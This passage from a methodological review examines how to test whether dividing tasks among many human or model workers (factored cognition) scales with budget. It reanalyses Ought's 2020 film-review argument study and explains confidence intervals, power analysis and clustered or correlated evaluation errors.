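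McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. This means a gain of less than 0.3 points between half the cap and the full cap. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one or two successes in that range could change whether a curve counts as flat. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had stopped improving on HealthBench before 16,000.

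A curve can also be flat because runs don't use their whole budget. The software ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, and on HealthBench nearly every run ended that way. The curve out to 10 million tokens therefore mostly describes runs that stopped long before reaching that limit. A tree's curve could go flat for the same reason if workers return time they can't use.

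Cybersecurity tasks showed some of the steadiest growth in accuracy. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 percent of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget. The company Irregular ran similar tests with up to 1,000 turns per run and also found continued gains, especially for models released from November 2025.

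Irregular also proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at tiny budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and eventually rises again as failed runs get longer. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5 percent success at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million. If every run used its full budget, each success would take 40 million tokens at the lower budget and 167 million, about four times as many, at the higher one.

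These experiments only give one agent more compute, so they don't isolate the effect of decomposition, but they are useful as baselines. If a single agent gains 12 points when its budget grows tenfold, a 12-point gain from a tree over the same range is not evidence that splitting the task helps.

A tree's curve also takes more compute to measure than an agent's. An agent can submit an answer at any time, so one long run gives a score for every smaller budget. A tree needs separate runs for each budget, because a half-finished tree usually has no answer at its root and the plan for 1,000 calls would differ from the plan for 100.

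### Measured curves that vary the splitting

Ought's 2020 study compared human trees of depth one and depth two, and similar comparisons now exist for models. Zhang and colleagues varied how deeply their recursive system, with GPT-5 as the main model, could split its work. At depth one, the main model can call ordinary models on pieces of the input. At greater depths, the models it calls can also write code and make calls of their own.

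| Score (average cost) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 62.0 ($0.11) | 66.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG (label and count entries) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG-Pairs (find matching pairs) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

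The last row is the best evidence here that deeper splitting can help. The score rose by 18 points while the cost rose by only 6 cents, so extra compute probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the test has only 20 questions, and some of the improvement may come from letting the lower models write code. On the code-repository questions, the score rose and then fell.

Greater depth didn't reliably cost more. Research across documents cost about half as much at depth three as at depth one. The depth setting is only a maximum, and a system that splits its work well may need fewer calls. A chart of accuracy against depth therefore doesn't show how accuracy changes with budget. Experimenters should plot accuracy against the actual budget and label each point with its depth.

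In Wang's replication, accuracy fell or stayed level when the maximum depth increased from one to two. DeepSeek v3.2's score fell from 42.1 to 33.7 on OOLONG and from 85 to 70 percent on the simple search task. The OOLONG result is weak evidence that accuracy falls with depth, because the test had so few questions that the drop amounts to less than two of them. The average search time nearly quadrupled, to 345 seconds. In one search for "magic numbers" hidden in a text, the model ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

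An early experiment by EleutherAI, an AI research group, is sometimes relevant here because it also reports accuracy by depth. It gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, arithmetic expressions with one, two or three levels of nesting:

| Levels of nesting | Step by step | Direct answer | Direct answer with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

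The padding was a string of blank tokens that made the direct version as long as the step-by-step one, so the model had as much computation available before it answered. This control suggests that the written steps helped, rather than the extra length. But depth here measures how hard the question is, so the drop in accuracy at greater depth doesn't show how accuracy changes with budget. The model also saw its earlier steps as it worked, unlike an isolated worker in a tree.

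In a second test, closer to factored cognition, GPT-3 evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions, using separate queries to split each problem and combine the answers. It got 22.0, 5.7 and 0.9 percent right at the three depths, compared with 2.8, 0.6 and 0 percent when it answered directly. On harder word problems, where each step required some insight, the model still scored close to the 20 percent it would get by guessing when it wrote out steps.

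### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the tree that used the most calls on a single problem in this group and relied most on votes. The problem was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

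For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it got every move right. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since those were often signs of confused reasoning.

The researchers also derived a formula for the chance of finishing without an error. If there are s steps, each reply is right with probability p, and the winning answer needs a lead of k votes:

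P = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of completing the puzzle with a single vote per move is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 percent and takes about 2.1 million replies in total. A lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent and takes about 3.2 million. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

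The number of moves per call affects cost much more. If one call handles many moves, two replies seldom agree on all of them, so the system needs far more replies before one answer wins. With an error rate of 1 percent per move and a 95 percent target for the whole puzzle, the formulas imply that giving each call 100 moves costs about twice as much as giving it one, and giving it 1,000 moves costs about 17,000 times as much.

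As in the 13-node tree, this depends on errors being mostly independent. In a trial of 10,000 moves that the model answered twice, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the problem.

This is strong evidence that splitting and voting together can carry out a very long procedure. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis, describes the voting as "stochastic redundancy" added to the decomposition, and both parts were necessary. But the experiment doesn't test whether workers can figure out how to split a problem, because the researchers supplied the strategy and defined a step as one move. A larger budget added more votes on the same steps. A short computer program also solves the puzzle,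 as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that can run code would get the answer much more cheaply.

They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or whether finding the division would take too much computation. In preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, they had agents propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals, and they call the results promising. A budget curve for that system would come closer to testing the hypothesis, since the workers would have to find the steps themselves.

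### Trees that people can afford may be too small

One objection is that experiments with people can't test the hypothesis, because the trees that iterated amplification tries to approximate are enormous. If every worker asks two sub-questions, a tree with 100 levels has about 10³⁰ workers, and training could in principle approximate it in about 100 rounds. A tree of that size could try a huge number of ideas and keep the few that work, which no group of 50 volunteers can do. So the hypothesis could be true even if no group of people who haven't read a textbook ever solves one of its hard exercises.

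This is a fair defence of the hypothesis as Ought stated it, but a weaker defence of the training scheme. Each round of iterated amplification relies on a small group doing at least slightly better than one worker, and experimenters can test this with small trees. If accuracy were flat up to a million nodes and rose only afterwards, training could not get past the flat part.

Models have also made much larger trees affordable. At the prices used earlier, a million calls to Claude Haiku 5.5, each reading 600 tokens and writing 150, would cost about $135. At 90 seconds per call, people would need 25,000 hours to do the same work, which would cost $500,000 at $20 an hour. A million calls is still far below 10³⁰, but it is enough to plot accuracy across five factors of ten in budget. The main drawback is that a model knows far more than H does, so its tree may do well because of what each worker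 already knows.

### Some tasks divide, but most may not

The other objection is that trees can succeed, but this doesn't prove much. People can divide some work very well, as on assembly lines. But supervising a very capable AI system would require dividing nearly every problem that comes up, including subproblems. If a project has 100 parts and each has a 99 percent chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are is 37 percent.

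Ordinary workplaces give some reason for pessimism. In engineering, the best fix for a laser problem may be to change an algorithm elsewhere in the design, and only someone who understands both will notice. Large organisations don't seem to overcome such problems by growing.

Defenders of factored cognition reply that a tree differs from a company in useful ways. Its workers can be copies with the same goals, so they have less reason to compete for credit, and a good procedure for working together has to be invented only once. Small teams also often do better than individuals. But even workers with shared goals can each accept a claim that is persuasive but wrong and pass it up to the root, and a larger tree will produce more such claims. If this effect dominates, accuracy should rise at first and then fall as the budget grows, a pattern experimenters can look for.

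The objection is right that a rising curve on one task shows only that this task can be divided. The million-move puzzle was a good test of voting partly because it divides so neatly, but that also makes it weak evidence about tasks in general. Experimenters can get better evidence by drawing tasks at random from the kind of work they care about, before they know which ones split easily. They should also publish a separate curve for each task, because average accuracy can keep rising while a tenth of the tasks stay at zero, and an overseer most needs to know about those.

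It also helps to separate new successes from more reliable ones. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as unlocked once a model has solved it in at least two independent runs, and separately measure how often the model solves its unlocked tasks. Applied to a tree, these measures would show whether a larger budget lets it answer questions it could never answer before or only makes it more reliable on those it could. The hypothesis depends on the tree answering new questions, but more votes can easily improve reliability alone.

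## Small samples and what past experiments can support

Ought came closest to measuring a budget curve for people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), a study by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and colleagues. They had people judge claims about film reviews using trees of three depths, which scored 55, 65 and 69 percent. The rise is consistent with the factored cognition hypothesis, but the deepest trees also took the most work, and with only about 50 claims, chance could easily explain the difference between the last two scores.

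### How the study worked

In each trial, an expert read a random film review by Roger Ebert. She then wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations," that she considered either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. Whether or not the claim was true, she built an argument for it out of smaller claims and short quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

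The researchers tested each claim in three versions:

- Depth 0: the claim alone.
- Depth 1: the claim with supporting quotes and rebuttal quotes.
- Depth 2: the claim with smaller claims that support it, quotes that support each smaller claim, and rebuttal quotes.

The judges didn't see the review, and each judgment covered one step. For some steps, a judge read the quotes behind a smaller claim and estimated how likely that claim was to be true. For others, a judge read the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the smaller claims were. The average depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps, and at least four people judged each step.

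The experts had already split the questions for these judges, so the study tests whether isolated people can check an argument, not whether they can come up with one. Checking may be the more important skill for oversight, since a capable model could write the argument and people could check it.

Ought combined several estimates for one step by taking a percentile. If four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent. A step passes if this number is above a threshold, and the tree accepts the main claim only if every step passes. With a threshold of 50 percent, a tree whose steps score 80, 90, 75 and 20 percent rejects the claim because the last step fails.

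These are the main results:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that are true) | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 55% (28 of 51) | 65% (33 of 51) | 69% (34 of 49) |

Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim is the more dangerous mistake for an overseer. The trees were good at avoiding that mistake, but they did so by rejecting most claims. Rejecting every claim would give 51 percent accuracy. At depth 2, the tree judged 34 claims correctly, 24 of which were false claims it rejected, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

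The columns cover slightly different sets of claims because Ought made 51 trees but had enough judgments on every step for only 49. Depth 1 got 33 of 51 right, so with the same settings it got between 31 and 33 of those 49 right. Depth 2 got 34 of the 49 right, so the second level of splitting gained between one and three correct answers.

### Settings chosen after the fact

The percentiles and thresholds in the table differ because Ought chose them separately for each depth after seeing the data. It looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 percent.

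The depth 0 results show that this kind of tuning can raise scores by itself. The judges had no evidence, and their median estimate was 50 percent for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right on 20 of 51 claims. Yet the tuned settings gave an accuracy of 55 percent and perfect precision, because they accepted two claims and both happened to be true.

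A scoring rule that guesses at random on 49 claims has about an 8 percent chance of getting at least 30 (61 percent) right. If an experimenter tries ten such rules and reports the best, the chance that it does this well is about 55 percent. Ought could choose among thousands of combinations of percentile and threshold. Most of them give similar verdicts, so they amount to fewer independent tries, but nobody knows how many.

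The depth-2 results change a lot under other settings:

| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% (the tuned setting) | 10 | 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 90% | 67% |
| 25th, 25% | 23 | 16 | 59% | 65% |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 60% | 59% |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 60% | 55% |

Ought published the rates for most of these settings, and the counts are calculated from those rates. The third row is based on Ought's description of a chart. In the fourth row, the rates imply eight false positives, but Ought's discussion of the same setting lists nine. The discrepancy is only one false positive, but that is also the smallest possible difference between depths 1 and 2.

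The third row is also the best evidence that the method detects something. When Ought scored steps by their 25th percentile, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25 percent, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. If weak steps were equally common in both groups, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 percent of the time. So Ought seems right that isolated judges can distinguish *some* valid arguments from invalid ones, even though the accuracy figures are unreliable.

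The usual protection against tuning is pre-registration, which means publishing the scoring rule and planned comparisons before collecting data. Ought had chosen a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but decided the new setup was too different for the threshold to be useful. It listed pre-registration as an improvement for next time. Another option is to tune the settings on half the trees and score the other half, but that would leave only about 25 trees for the test.

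### What each depth cost

The three depths also had very different budgets:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments in total | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Steps per tree | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Judgments per tree | 16.9 | 7.0 | 31.7 |

(Ought printed 18.86 judgments per step for depth 0. But 826 divided by 49 is 16.86, so this is probably a typing error.)

Depth 2 used 4.5 times as many judgments per tree as depth 1, or 1,208 more in total, and produced at most three more correct answers. To compare the depths using the same number of judgments, Ought could have collected 32 on each depth-1 tree. Since judges disagreed widely about the same step, the extra judgments might have helped depth 1 considerably.

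Ought kept the number of judgments per step nearly constant, at 7.0 for depth 1 and 7.5 for depth 2. This makes the comparison closer to a fair test of whether a second level helps, so the study provides some evidence on that question, but not on whether the second level is worth the money.

The tuned rule for depth 2 uses the 1st percentile of seven or eight estimates, which is practically the lowest one, so a single sceptical judge can make the whole tree reject a claim. If each judgment of a sound step has a 3 percent chance of falling below the threshold, a true claim survives 32 judgments 38 percent of the time, which is close to what happened in the study. If Ought doubled the number of judges, the claim would survive only 14 percent of the time. Buying more judgments under this rule can therefore make a tree reject more true claims, so its budget curve could fall for a reason unrelated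 to splitting.

These counts leave out the experts, who between them read every review twice and wrote all the arguments. That makes sense only if the experts stand in for an AI system whose work is cheap.

Even then, the obvious baseline is a judge who reads the review. Ought mentions that a review might have 5,000 characters, which takes three or four minutes to read. It didn't publish how long judgments took, but if each took one minute, the 32 judgments on a depth-2 tree would use enough time for about seven people to read the whole review and vote.

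### How uncertain the accuracies are

If Ought had drawn 49 other claims of the same kind, the tree would have got a different number right. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the accuracy on all such claims, using a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With p as the observed accuracy, n as the number of trees and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

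For depth 2, with 34 of 49 right, the interval is 68 percent plus or minus 12.5 points, or 55 to 80 percent. For depth 1, with 33 of 51 right, it is 51 to 76 percent. Both intervals treat the settings as if Ought had fixed them in advance, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is more common and gives similar answers here, but it fails for smaller groups. At depth 2 the tree accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true. The simple formula gives an interval of 74 to 108 percent for its precision, while Wilson's gives 62 to 98 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such formulas on simulated data and found that the simple one is usually too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian equivalent. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*,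 also recommends Wilson's interval for small tests with right-or-wrong scores, and strongly advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

### Why the tree is the unit of analysis

The study collected 2,722 judgments, but its sample size is the number of trees, because each tree produces only one right or wrong verdict. A thirtieth judgment on a tree makes that verdict more stable but doesn't show how the method would do on another review. Treating the 1,552 judgments at depth 2 as separate observations with 69 percent accuracy would therefore be a serious mistake, and would shrink the interval to between 67 and 72 percent.

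Statisticians call observations that share a source a cluster. The more alike the members of a cluster are, the less each additional one adds. For clusters of m questions each, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two questions in the same cluster. If an experimenter asks 30 questions about each of 20 books and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so the 600 questions are equivalent to about 154 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a real example, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary between samples, was 0.44 points when all the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages.

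Ought avoided this problem by making only one tree per review. But its employees wrote the claims, and some participants contributed many hours, so the 49 trees share authors and judges. If one expert tended to write confusing claims, that would affect several trees. Treating the trees as 49 independent observations is still slightly optimistic.

### Comparing two methods on the same questions

Depths 1 and 2 were tested on the same claims, which makes the comparison more precise. A confusing claim lowers accuracy at both depths, so it does little to show which is better. The useful claims are those that one depth gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test uses only these, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes it as the standard test for paired comparisons of accuracy.

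Suppose the two depths disagreed on ten of the 49 claims and depth 2 was right on six, for a net lead of two. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38 percent of the time, so this would be little evidence of a difference. Depth 2 would have to be right on nine of the ten to reach the usual standard of significance, a lead of 16 percentage points over all 49 claims. Ought published its full dataset, so anyone could count the actual disagreements.

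How many claims would be enough? A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. Suppose the true accuracies are 65 and 70 percent. If each method answers its own separate set of questions, the number needed per method is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.675 × (1 − 0.675) / 0.05²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. The 0.675 is the average of the two accuracies, and 0.05 is the difference between them. The answer is about 1,380 questions for each method, or 2,760 in total.

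If both methods answer the same questions and disagree on a share d of them, the approximate formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.05²

If the two methods disagree on 20 percent of questions (d = 0.2), about 630 questions are enough, with each method answering all of them. The required number is proportional to the disagreement rate, so it would be about 310 at 10 percent and 940 at 30 percent. Twenty percent is a reasonable guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across many pairs of language models, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a question is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. At 67.5 percent accuracy, this implies that they disagree on about 22 percent of questions.

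Larger differences need far fewer questions:

| True accuracies | Separate questions, for each method | Same questions for both, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 65% and 70% | 1,380 | 630 |
| 65% and 75% | 330 | 160 |
| 65% and 80% | 140 | 70 |

With 49 claims, and results that differ between the two depths on 20 percent of them, a study has 80 percent power only for differences of about 18 points or more. If the second level of splitting raised accuracy by 10 points, Ought had about a one in three chance of detecting it. The study therefore provides almost no evidence for or against a rise in accuracy from depth 1 to depth 2.

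Other experiments on decomposition were also small. Mosaic had seven sessions, Relay had 40 puzzles, and Santos's tax pilot had 40 cases. Studies of this size can show that something is possible, because that takes only one genuine success, and they can detect very large effects. They can't rank two methods that differ by 5 points. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments that work on AI testing, recommends using a power analysis to check whether a test has enough questions. The calculation takes a minute and is most useful before paying for the data. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does it automatically.

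### What went wrong in individual trees

Ought also read each mistake, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent. This part of the study depends much less on sample size.

In eight of the nine listed false positives, the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review makes clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, since one of the characters is a college graduate. But the evidence was spread across the text, and the second expert could rebut the claim only with quotes limited to about 200 characters. A person who sees only the quotes might reasonably think the claim is more than 60 percent likely to be true, while someone who has read the review would put it below 10 percent.

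Eight of the nine also had steps that were too complex, so the tree hadn't really divided the work into easy pieces. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges accepted the argument, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. Nobody could point out the gap, because it isn't stated in any quote from the review.

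The trees also rejected 12 true claims. In six cases the evidence was indirect. For example, a reviewer might convey that a film is good by describing its scenes at length without saying so. Ought expected larger trees to help with these cases. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections, and better quality control might fix those with less work than a deeper tree would.

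Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Ought reviewed the errors and decided that three of the claims behind the false positives weren't necessarily false, and that the truth of five claims behind the false negatives was ambiguous. Eight of the 49 entries in the answer key are therefore doubtful, while depth 2 led depth 1 by at most three claims. The review didn't cover the claims that the trees got right, so there may be more doubtful entries among those.

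### The researchers' own criticisms

Ought published a long list of flaws with the results. The experts wrote each claim and its argument together, with instructions to choose claims that depth-2 trees could support best. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. Because the trees were small, the claims also had to stay close to the text, so the results may not apply to claims that need more inference.

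The node limits also differed between depths. A depth-1 judge saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttals. A depth-2 judge who evaluated the main claim saw up to 400 characters of smaller claims and 200 of rebuttals, though some of the extra text was standard wording that carried no information.

Both flaws should have favoured depth 2, but it still didn't clearly do better. Ought made this point about the extra text. The result is a mild reason to doubt that the second level helped much, but with so few claims, a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

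Other flaws could bias the results in either direction. Some steps had many more judgments than others, and the instructions to judges changed slightly during the study. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, which could let them see more of the argument than an isolated worker should. Ought tried to prevent this through scheduling, and excluded judgments from people who reported that they had seen too much. It also suspected that judges disagreed so much because the task was unclear, and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

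Evans (2020) announced the results on an AI alignment forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. One reader, Wei Dai, later commented that the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had discussed.

In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, recalled that choosing the right task for the early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. The possible tasks included essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasts. When an experiment failed, it was hard to know whether the mechanism didn't work or whether a more stripped-down task would have tested it better. He said the findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and he doubted that they would hold up in real use.

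With 5,000 trees, Ought would have known its method's accuracy on film reviews to within about a percentage point, but the study would still have covered only one kind of task.

### What model workers change

Experiments that were too expensive to run with people are now affordable with models. To compare depths 1 and 2 on 630 claims, Ought would have needed about 24,400 human judgments, nine times as many as it collected in the whole study. At the prices used earlier, running 630 of the 17-call trees on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $116.

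Experimenters can also reduce noise by running the same tree many times. Miller separates the variance of a score into a part due to which questions are in the test and a part due to a model answering the same question differently each time. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. The test can reliably detect a difference of about 13 points with one answer per question, and about 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would lower this only to about 6.6 points, because the test has just 198 questions.

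In Wang's measurements, randomness in models' answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did, so averaging several answers to each question can make the comparison much more precise. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models normally have to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. A difference of 2 to 4 points is enough when the comparison is paired by question and each model's score is averaged over several answers.

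But making trees cheaper doesn't increase the number of independent questions. Changing the names and numbers in ten arithmetic problems can turn them into 100. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), a model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. Less precision is lost when problems from one source have less in common. For example, 40 software tasks from two code repositories were about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

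Adjusting the error bars afterwards doesn't fully solve this. With ten templates, 95 percent intervals that allowed for the clusters contained the true score only 85 percent of the time, and with two repositories, only 53 percent. It is hard to estimate how much sources differ from a test with only two. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating those differences from earlier results on other problems or by other models. An experimenter with trees could do the same after a pilot.

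The experimenter also has to decide which questions the score should cover. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A test of the factored cognition hypothesis needs accuracy on the wider population. Its intervals are wider, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population.

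Running more trees doesn't remove shared errors. If one model fills every node in 10,000 trees, the narrow error bars describe only that model. Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate. In one collection of tests, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

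The choice of prompt and model adds uncertainty that ordinary error bars leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied models that grade text and found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small. More data made the problem worse, since the intervals narrowed around a value that depended on one prompt and model. A tree whose judges are models has the same weakness. To measure this uncertainty, the experimenter has to repeat the experiment with several prompts and models and report how much the results vary.

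Model graders cause a further problem when the answers are essays or plans and there is no answer key. They tend to give longer responses higher scores, so if trees produce longer answers than single models, the trees may score higher for that reason alone. Experimenters often check a grader against a few human ratings, find high agreement, and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations, this often produced false findings. For many measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of the answers, with an absolute minimum of 15, and using it to estimate and correct the grader's bias.
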